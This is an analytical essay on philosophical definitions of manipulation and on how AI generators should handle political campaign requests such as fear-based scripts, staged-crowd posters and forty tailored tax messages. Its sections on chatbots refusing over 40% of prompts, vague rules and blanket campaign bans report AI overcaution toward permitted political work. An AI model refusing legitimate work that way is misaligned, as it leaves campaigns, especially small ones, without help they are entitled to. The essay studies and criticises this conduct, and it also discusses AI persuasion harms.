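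Little that a campaign does bypasses voters' reasoning, but it can still manipulate them. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a presidential candidate called Jones who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. Jones manipulates these voters through their reasoning, because they have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them and conclude that they should vote for him.

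Widening the definition of manipulation to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. It would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, even if smokers learned nothing new from them, and dressing up for a job interview. A flattering campaign poster is much like dressing up for an interview, since everyone expects a candidate to look her best. Some philosophers instead treat emotion as part of reason. The smoking pictures then no longer count as manipulation, but the definition no longer helps to tell manipulative emotional appeals from honest ones.

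### Influence that people don't notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. One of Gorin's medical cases fits this definition well. A doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down a treatment, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She turns it down and never learns that the wording made the difference.

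However, much apparent manipulation happens openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to play on her emotions. She reads them anyway and comes away more resentful of the media and the left. In a real case, the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that people often cite the advertisement as manipulation although neither its appeal to fear nor its purpose was hidden.

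A defender of the hiddenness test can reply that Marianne and the Daisy viewers could have resisted. If they gave in, they acted on a bad reason, which people often do without being manipulated. Klenk answers that hiddenness is the wrong test. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman's ploy stops being manipulative once the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done the same thing. The test might also lead governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Experiments by Carrella and colleagues support Klenk's practical point, since pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored advertisements.

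### Too little reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate, and that it is more manipulative the further it falls short. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that sets unflattering photographs of an opponent to frightening music, while an announcer reads accurate quotations taken out of context so that the opponent looks ridiculous and scary.

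In another example, officials warn people that failing to do something will triple their risk of dying from heart disease. The warning is true, but the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and few people would worry much if they heard it that way. Sunstein considers the "triple" version manipulative, at least mildly, though he thinks it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

The definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Without it, Sunstein would have to call it manipulation when a friend describes an option in a cheerful voice, or when a politician argues for same-sex marriage by describing couples' lives in a moving way. But he doesn't say how much deliberation is sufficient, and the right amount seems to vary with the situation. For example, nobody would call it manipulation when a passenger shouts that the car is about to crash, even though the driver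 has no time to deliberate.

Sunstein also finds manipulation in every political campaign, so a company that banned everything meeting his definition would have to refuse most campaign work. He reserves the stronger ethical objection for manipulators who have selfish or venal goals and succeed in subverting or bypassing people's deliberation. Campaigns nearly always want something for themselves, so in politics the strength of the objection depends mostly on how much the audience deliberates.

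### Leading people astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to whatever matters most in it. For Noggle, to manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from what the manipulator believes is its ideal setting.

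Noggle's most useful example for truthful content concerns a couple, Jack and Jill. Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning a large lay-off. While they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible lay-off so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her worry is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. By contrast, Noggle does not count it as manipulation when someone vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. That method is just as emotional, but the speaker is trying to move the listener towards the right response.

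The sincere racist is the hardest case for this account. He stirs up racial fears that he believes are justified, so by Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating anyone, while a cynic who uses the same words is. Noggle accepts this, and compares him to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so isn't lying. He adds that racism is a separate fault and may be worse than manipulation. The reply is consistent, but it means that a campaign whose staff believe what they say could spread any amount of unfounded fear without manipulating voters.

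Noggle's later work discusses a further difficulty with campaign advertisements, which dozens of people may help make. If the strategist thinks the danger an advertisement warns about is exaggerated but the scriptwriter is terrified of it, it isn't clear whose opinion determines whether the advertisement is manipulative.

Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which a manipulator introduces a state of mind that is in fact faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks of it. The racist counts as a manipulator under this standard. But someone then has to decide how much fear or anger is correct, and Noggle doubts that any objective standard exists, since reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance.

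The political theorist Keith Dowding, as summarised by Noggle, offers speakers a simpler check. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion himself, for the same reasons he gives the audience. A politician fails this check if he fears immigration because new citizens could vote for the other party but tells voters to fear it because of crime, even if every crime he mentions took place.

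### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin argues, against all the accounts so far, that manipulation need not involve a fault in how the audience comes to think, feel or decide. In his example, Candidate Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters, adopts the most popular positions and argues for them persuasively. After winning, she starts aggressively pushing through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so her voters had good reasons and acted on them. She still seems to have manipulated them, because she cared about those reasons only as a way of getting votes.

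Green's voters would probably say that her real offence was concealing her main aim, and the hidden-influence account handles the case better than the accounts Gorin mainly argues against. But the concealment lies in the campaign as a whole. If Green asked a generator for a well-argued speech on cheaper childcare, neither the request nor the speech would contain anything wrong.

On Klenk's definition, a person manipulates when she wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of bringing it about without regard to whether the method reveals any reasons the other person has to do so. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness". He now calls it "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word too often suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues, against accounts like Noggle's,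 that a manipulator need not want to lead anyone astray, and it treats broken norms of belief and emotion as a side effect of manipulation and not its aim.

Ordinary campaign testing closely fits this description. Suppose staff test twenty versions of an advertisement and run the one that persuades the most people, without asking whether it works by informing viewers or by unsettling them. Even if the most informative version wins, they chose it for its score and would have run a misleadingly scary one if that had scored higher.

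Parenting is a difficult case for Klenk's definition of manipulation. A father who turns tooth-brushing into a game wants his two-year-old to have clean teeth, and he doesn't much mind whether the child understands why they matter. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate their children in this way and suspects that it is often permissible. His definition therefore covers a lot of influence without settling whether it is objectionable.

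Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will succeed. Shlomo Cohen comes to share that doubt after reviewing the attempts in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of his book. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, and an influence can have more or fewer of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes people can skip the definition, identify the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This approach would suit companies that forbid "manipulative" techniques without defining them, because a reviewer can more easily check whether a message exploits a bereavement than whether it manipulates.

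### In defence of political emotion

Few of these philosophers object to emotion itself, and political theorists have long defended it. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle names three means of persuasion: the speaker's character, the audience's feelings and the argument. He then explains what provokes each feeling. He defines fear as pain at the prospect of something destructive or painful, so a person who feels none when real danger is near has failed to grasp the danger. Aristotle adds that fear makes people deliberate, because nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation.

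Two modern political theorists have revived this line of thought. In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), Bryan Garsten argues against a tradition running from Hobbes through Rousseau to Kant, which distrusted rhetoric and wanted citizens to defer to a single public standard of judgement. He answers that speakers have to begin from what their listeners already believe and feel, because people use those beliefs and feelings to judge. He distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and from pandering, in which a speaker merely repeats an audience's own opinions. In *Civil Passions* (2008), Sharon Krause draws on Hume to argue that people can't decide anything without caring about something, and that impartial judgement needs feelings that take other people's concerns into account.

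The hospital script in Request A illustrates the defence. A table can show that the journey to the nearest emergency department will rise from 10 minutes to 40, but a scene in the back of an ambulance shows what the extra half-hour means to a man having a heart attack. Someone who watches the scene and is alarmed has understood the closure better than someone who reads the table and is unconcerned.

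If emotions ought to draw attention to what matters, as Noggle holds, then a speaker can also mislead people by keeping them calm. A health authority that announced the closure as a "revision of regional access times" would be accurate, but it might well be hoping to keep people from noticing the closure. Noggle's examples of emotional speech that does not seem manipulative include many of Churchill's wartime speeches and public warnings about texting while driving.

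### The case against mass emotional appeals

Aristotle also gives the opposing argument. Early in the *Rhetoric* he complains about speakers who move a judge to anger, envy or pity, and compares this to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Hobbes later wrote that the aim of eloquence is victory, and that it reaches the truth only by accident. The worry is that a strong feeling crowds out all other considerations, even if the feeling has a real cause.

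Gorin gives a political example in which some officials want a law that will tighten their grip on power and enrich their patrons. They first frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the bill as a security measure. Fearful citizens give too much weight to safety and don't examine the rest of the bill, so it passes with little opposition.

Repetition makes the objection stronger. An advertisement about one real crime may be proportionate, but a voter who sees sixty such advertisements in a month may come to believe that crime is far more common than it is, although no single advertisement gave her that idea. She also can't ask an advertisement for the figures, as she could ask a speaker at a public meeting.

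The evidence on emotion doesn't settle the dispute. Brader's experiment suggested that fear makes voters deliberate, as Aristotle claimed, but later pooled studies offered little support for this. On present evidence, the critics have a better case for limiting how often voters see frightening material than for having a generator refuse to write one frightening script.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

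*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, contrasts rational persuasion with manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, such as losing her savings. Process harm comes from how the system influenced her, and it can occur even if she ends up better off.

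Whether persuasion is manipulative is a separate question from whether it harms its target. A chatbot could use honest arguments to talk someone into a risky investment that ruins him, or exploit someone's loneliness to get her to see a doctor she badly needs. Most philosophers would still find something wrong in the second case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any writers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

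The distinction matters more than usual for campaign messages because the outcome is a vote. A company that wants to be even-handed can't treat a vote for either side as a harm, and the harm threshold in the EU's AI Act excludes most election persuasion for a similar reason. An objection to honest campaign content therefore has to be about how it persuades people, unless the message also threatens something such as a person's safety.

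El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms through which generative AI can persuade harmfully:

- building trust and rapport
- seeming human
- personalising the message
- deceiving people or lacking transparency
- using manipulative strategies, such as pressure to conform, negative emotions, scapegoating and threats
- altering the setting in which people choose

Several techniques on this list mainly concern chatbots that talk to the people they influence. A generator that writes a leaflet builds no rapport with the leaflet's readers. The techniques on the list can also signal manipulation without proving it. Churchill stirred negative emotions, for example, and a leaflet on bus passes personalises its message. Someone still has to judge whether the emotion or personal detail helps readers see a reason or distracts them from one.

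### What can a generator tell from a prompt?

Each account requires different facts, and a prompt contains only some of them.

| Account | What the generator would need to know | What a prompt can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether the audience will reason about the message | Extreme techniques, such as an image too brief to notice |
| Hidden influence | Whether the audience will be aware of the influence | An instruction to disguise the purpose |
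| Sunstein | How much the audience will reflect | Whether the message offers anything to reflect on |
| Noggle | What feelings the campaign itself thinks are fitting | An admission that the danger is exaggerated |
| Klenk | Why the campaign chose this method | An instruction to use whatever works |
| Objective fit | What the facts are and how strong a feeling they justify | The facts supplied and the feeling requested |

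Tests of intent work only when users reveal that they mean to manipulate. A request to "make them panic, even though the risk is tiny" fails Noggle's test, but a user who leaves out the last six words hasn't revealed whether they think panic is warranted. Noggle thought that even people could rarely apply his test to one another. To know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, an observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concluded that society should encourage people to examine their own intentions, since it could seldom fairly punish strangers for manipulating. Dowding's check has the same limit, because a campaign can use it on itself but a generator can't find out whether the candidate is really afraid.

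Tests of the listener's state work no better, because the listener isn't part of the conversation in which the script is written. The same script could go to a public meeting that will argue about it for an hour or to someone scrolling past at midnight.

Klenk's test is unusual because a developer could apply it to the generator itself. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely, because a user with no bad intentions may still receive text that influences people in the wrong way. For example, the reply-picking system in the Levers study selected drafts only by how persuasive they were likely to be, whether or not they persuaded by revealing reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate without intentions of its own, but the developer has intentions and knows what it trained the system to maximise.

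The test that a generator can partly apply to a campaign's request is whether the emotion fits the evidence, because the prompt may contain both. The burglary video claims an 8% rise. Suppose the town has 50,000 homes and burglaries went from 500 to 540 in a year. A household's yearly risk rose from 1% to 1.08%, a much smaller danger than an intruder at the bedroom door tonight suggests. In the hospital script, every patient who depends on the nearest emergency department faces another 30 minutes on the road, so the fear fits the evidence much better.

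The comparison has to cover the person blamed as well as the danger. Nuclear war was a real danger in 1964, so the fear Daisy evoked was fitting. Fear of Goldwater was fitting only if there was evidence that he would start a nuclear war, and the advertisement merely insinuated that he would. The Willie Horton advertisement of 1988, which Noggle pairs with Daisy, concerned a Black man convicted of murder who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison under a Massachusetts programme. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, was governor at the time. The crimes happened, but one man's crimes can't show how dangerous the programme was. A generator could detect both gaps in the evidence without knowing the motives behind either advertisement.

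The test is harder to apply when figures are missing. A prompt that gives only "up 8%" doesn't show whether the town had 500 burglaries or 12, and a campaign can leave out any facts that would weaken the effect. The test is even harder to apply to flattery. The sunlit poster in Request B presents no evidence about the candidate to compare with the admiration it is meant to produce.

The most serious objection is that a generator would be taking sides if it ruled on how much people should fear immigration, climate change or a tax rise, since that is often what the election is about. It is less likely to take sides when it compares how large, likely or close a message makes a danger seem with the figures the user supplied. Two voters can agree that the risk rose from 1% to 1.08% and still disagree about how much that should worry them.

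## How should a generator answer a campaign's request?

Nearly every policy would let a generator write the frightening hospital script in Request A. The result for the sunlit poster in Request B depends largely on how each policy treats its image of a crowd that never gathered. The policies are evenly split on the forty property-tax messages in Request C. The table applies each policy on its own, although real companies combine several, and shows whether the generator would produce what the campaign asked for.

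| Policy | A: hospital script | B: sunlit poster | C: forty tax messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all campaign work | No | No | No |
| Refuse targeted content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit volume and distribution | Yes, if a person will speak it | Doubtful, because campaigns make posters to distribute them | No |
| Refuse only deception and concealment | Yes | Yes, unless viewers will think the crowd is real | Yes, unless the versions contradict each other |
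| Produce but label or stylize | Yes, with a note that AI wrote it | Yes, as a drawing or with a label | Yes, with a note on each version |
| Leave it to law and platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The instruction to make the hospital script frightening does not change any of these answers. As AEI notes, campaigns traditionally rely on fear, anger, hope and solidarity. A generator that refused emotional requests would therefore refuse most campaign writing. In Request A the longer journey justifies the fear, so the generator should write the script and keep to the figures.

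For the poster, the simplest answer is a crowd that is clearly drawn, which spares the generator from guessing what viewers will believe.

If a company leaves Request C to the law, how well voters are protected depends on where they live. A campaign in Austria would almost certainly need voters' explicit consent to target the messages online, while a campaign in Ohio generally would not.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

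If the campaign removes the crowd from Request B and leaves the candidate alone on a sunlit stage, the poster raises no question of deception. If the crowd stays, a company that refuses only deception has to judge whether viewers will think the crowd is real. If the campaign then adds "Dayton, Saturday night" to a photorealistic version, the poster presents as real an event that did not happen, and the company should refuse. A rule against targeting would allow all three posters, so a company with such a rule also needs a ban on deception. OpenAI has both.

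Suppose the campaign wants the hospital script rewritten as a letter to Margaret, a widow who has worried about her heart since her husband died waiting for an ambulance. Every sentence could still be true, so a rule against deception would not stop the letter, although a rule against targeting would. A deception-only policy looks weakest in this case. Anthropic does forbid "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", but its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. A company could add a narrow exception for messages that use a particular person's known weakness against them. That exception would not cover a letter to all widows who live alone, although such a letter might frighten Margaret just as much.

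A campaign might also ask for forty versions of one property-tax message because it wants forty drafts so that its manager can pick one, forty translations, or a different version for each of forty groups. A rule against targeting needs to stop only the group versions. A limit on distribution would also stop the translations if the campaign meant to send them all out, but it should allow the drafts. A filter that counts similar messages could flag all three. Under a policy that bans only deception, the number doesn't matter, because all forty versions can be accurate.

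Without the instruction "Use only the figures below", Request A would leave the generator to find its own evidence, some of which may be wrong. The generator should then ask for sources or mark the claims the campaign needs to check.

### Arguments for restriction

Even without a law, the time needed for writing has limited how many versions of a message a campaign produces. If a staff writer needs half an hour for each version, forty versions take 20 hours, so most campaigns would write three or four for their largest groups. A generator removes that limit because it can write all forty in minutes.

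This matters more when delivery is cheap. If the writer earns $40 an hour, the forty versions cost $800. Printing and posting 40,000 leaflets at 50 cents each costs another $20,000, so writing is about 4% of the total. Sending 40,000 emails might cost $40, so writing would be about 95%. The argument is therefore strong for emails and online comments and weak for leaflets. Tailored campaigning is also older than generators. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes data analytics and microtargeting as the bedrock of modern campaigns.

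Low costs make it harder for any one campaign to avoid using AI. In a Washington Post interview quoted by Slashdot, Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant who used to work at Meta, compared AI to negative advertising, which voters say they dislike but politicians keep using because it works. She described people on the left asking why they shouldn't use AI if the right does. A limit that applied to every campaign could relieve this pressure on both sides, but a single company can limit only its own customers.

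A law could bind everyone. *Regulating AI Persuasion*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, proposes bringing chatbots under existing campaign finance law. It cites an experiment from the 2025 Canadian election in which 1 in 11 voters who talked to a chatbot promoting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, switched their stated preference to him. But campaign finance law mostly regulates money, and a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations cheaply, so lawmakers might have to count conversations or messages as well as spending.

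OpenAI's main argument for its ban on scaled campaign messaging is that society needs time to work out norms for political uses of AI, and it says it will keep the ban in the meantime. Caution has some value here, because an election is hard to rerun after a mistake. OpenAI also has fewer other safeguards since it stopped testing new models for persuasion before release, as Fortune (2025) reported.

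But people can't easily develop norms for something they don't see. Campaigns already use these tools and say little about it, so a ban may delay the open use that norms would develop from. A company that wants to give norms time to develop could say what it is waiting for, for example by reviewing its limits against published evidence after each national election. Anthropic went from banning all campaign advocacy to banning mainly deception in less than two and a half years.

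Another worry is that one company's model may serve every side at once, whereas a consultant usually works for one party. A popular generator may write a Democrat's attack and the Republican's reply, then help a voter choose between them. Anthropic found that during the 2026 midterms, people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A slant in the model could therefore affect both the leaflets and the advice voters get about them, and the company would hold the plans of rival candidates.

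Printers and broadcasters also serve rival parties, and most people regard equal service as neutral. The comparison is imperfect because a printer doesn't write the leaflet. A stronger argument is that refusing requests doesn't remove the company's influence. The Oversight Board points out that governments, companies and international organisations increasingly rely on applications built on these models, which could unintentionally spread a model's restrictions on political criticism. A widely used model's refusals therefore need as much scrutiny as its answers.

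### Arguments for permission

Many objections to restriction rest on the view that private companies should not ration political speech. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary. He pointed out that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. An opinion piece in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, defends the Heartland Institute, a think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science. The piece argues that helping an organisation improve the branding of a lawful website does not belong in the same category as helping with fraud or violence, and warns that a political campaign could be the next target.

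The free-speech group FIRE contrasts two approaches. "User Empowerment" treats AI as a neutral tool and attributes harm to how people use it, so it would have the law punish fraud and harassment. "Preemptive Safetyism" regards some speech as inherently harmful and tries to block it before anyone creates it. Judging by these names, FIRE almost certainly prefers the first approach.

A company that refuses to write a message does not stop the campaign from writing and publishing its own. FIRE's argument is strongest when a model won't discuss a controversial subject at all. It is weaker for Request C, where the campaign could still discuss property tax with the model and leave with one finished message. The clarity of the rules also matters. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, assessed six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad and vague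 rules often restricted speech unduly. By April 2025 some models had become more open. The finding about vague rules is a good reason to reject a ban on "manipulative" content that leaves the word undefined, but a weaker reason to reject a clear limit on bulk email.

Supporters and opponents of restriction draw opposite conclusions from the First Amendment. Because no American government could ban the forty messages for their content, supporters can argue that companies are the only check on them. Opponents can answer that a company should not impose, without a vote or a court, a restriction that the Constitution forbids elected officials to impose. If only one generator in ten refuses, the campaign can use another, but if all ten refuse, the effect is close to that of a law.

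A complete ban probably hurts challengers and small campaigns most. A first-time candidate may have no other help with writing, unlike an incumbent with paid copywriters. Harbath said that not using AI in material for voters "can be a huge disadvantage". Political consultants also expect more campaigns to leave AI-generated advertisements to super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited sums, much as they already do with negative advertisements. Most challengers lack the wealthy allies this requires.

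Limits on volume are easier to defend against this objection. A candidate with 300 supporters has little use for forty versions of an email. But OpenAI's ban has no minimum size, so it covers her single email too. Exempting small mailings would help her, but the company usually can't tell how many people will receive a text, so it would have to rely on her word or on patterns of use.

Determined users can also download and run open-weight models themselves. The Verge reported that the group behind Dean.Bot, the banned candidate chatbot, planned to do this. Bernard notes that a stated policy does little against a determined bad actor, but most campaign workers are not that determined. Someone who needs an email by noon will probably accept a general version rather than learn to run a model, so refusals can make a practice less common even if they don't end it.

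If a company refuses to write an honest leaflet, the campaign may switch to an open-weight model with no watermark or monitoring, and the forty versions of the leaflet might never be checked for contradictory promises. Voters are no worse off when the company refuses to invent an endorsement, even if the campaign then switches models. The existence of open-weight models is therefore a better argument against restricting honest material than against restricting deception.

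### Equal treatment and how to test it

Whichever policy a company chooses, it has to give rival parties the same answer to the same request. A rule that blocks one party's leaflets more often than its rival's helps the rival, even if each refusal looks reasonable by itself.

Reason's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* quotes a report in which Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt found that most of the early chatbots they tested refused more than 40% of the prompts. On some topics, the chatbots were generally willing to argue for one side but not the other. The researchers described this evidence of bias as anecdotal.

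A policy of refusing all campaign work can be applied unevenly, even though it looks like the most even-handed option, because somebody has to decide what counts as campaign work. A model might treat a leaflet for gun owners as political and a leaflet for renters as community information. A company should therefore test its model on requests near the boundary as well as on requests that name a candidate.

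In a paired test, the tester writes the same request for two invented candidates from different parties. Both versions of Request A would use the same hospital figures and accuse the rival of voting for the closure. The tester would also write paired versions of Requests B and C and of small variations on them, such as an added crowd. Raters who can't see the party names would then record whether the model helped and how well, because giving one side a weaker script is also unequal treatment.

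Suppose a tester sends 400 different pairs of requests. The model helps both candidates in 340 pairs, refuses both in 20, helps only the Democrat in 30, and helps only the Republican in 10. It therefore refuses 7.5% of the Democratic requests and 12.5% of the Republican ones. The 40 pairs in which the answers differed are the evidence of bias. If the model favoured neither party, those pairs should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 tests. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so sending one pair 400 times would not be enough.

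Requests from real campaigns are harder to compare, because parties hold different positions and may not be equally accurate. If one party submits more false claims, a rule against deception should block more of its requests. Refusal rates in ordinary use, whether equal or unequal, therefore don't show whether a model is biased. Testers can avoid this problem by using matched requests, which hold the facts constant. They should also include independents and small parties, since a model could treat the two largest parties equally and everyone else worse.

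The Oversight Board's test of protest flyers used a similar design across countries. Outside reviewers can make a company's tests of itself more credible. In April 2026 Anthropic said that three outside groups were working with it to review how its models treat free expression, political conversations included. They are the Collective Intelligence Project, The Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation.

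US companies may also have a legal reason to keep such records. The New Republic reports that in 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which a company that steers its chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Published rules and test results would help a company defend itself. They would also help the public judge whether the agency favours one side when it decides what counts as ideological.

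Equal treatment of the parties isn't enough to determine which policy is best, because a company would meet that standard whether it granted or refused both parties' requests for forty messages.

### Middle courses and their costs

A generator could ask about a request's purpose before answering it. For Request B, it could ask whether the poster will name a place or date, and for Request A, whether a person will read the script aloud. These questions take an honest user a few seconds to answer, and the answers often supply the missing fact. A dishonest user can lie, but the company then has a record of the lie that it can use if the poster later appears as proof of turnout. The method works less well when a campaign's own software sends the requests, since nobody may be there to answer.

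When the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, it offered a version for a broad audience instead. Most experiments found that AI-written tailoring added little persuasion, so this substitution usually does little to hurt the campaign or protect voters. The loss is greater for groups that a general message serves badly, such as people who read another language or qualify for a special tax exemption. For Request C, a generator could present the broad version as advice. It could explain that a few general messages tested on real voters would probably work better than forty untested ones, and leave the choice to the campaign if company rules allow it.

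Disclosing the use of AI lets the campaign keep its message, but the campaign may lose some trust. The Post cites studies in which voters trusted messages less when they knew that AI had generated them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* warns that if people see AI outreach as damaging to public debate, the outreach may have consequences well beyond its effect on attitudes. Most of the loss of trust would fall on honest campaigns, because anyone can delete a disclosure from a text before sending it.

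Legal disclosure duties can also drive distributors away. Tech Policy Press's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* supports such duties but, given the platforms' withdrawal from the EU, advises other countries to work with platforms on how the rules will apply.

Verified accounts would give registered campaigns more freedom in return for more accountability. Rijo reports that Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, who can apply for access with "adjusted safeguards". A political version might require an official registration number and a named person who takes responsibility for the content. The generator could then write the forty property-tax messages, check them against each other and place them all in a public archive, where rivals and journalists could see what each group had received.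 The company could also compare messages across all of a campaign's accounts.

Verification would suit established parties best. A new candidate may not have registered yet, and a citizen who opposes a ballot measure may never need to. In a country where the government decides who can register, requiring a registration number could shut out the opposition. Verified campaigns would have to trust their names and unpublished strategy to a company that sells the same service to their opponents. Unverified users would therefore need a reasonable basic service, including help with an honest speech or leaflet.
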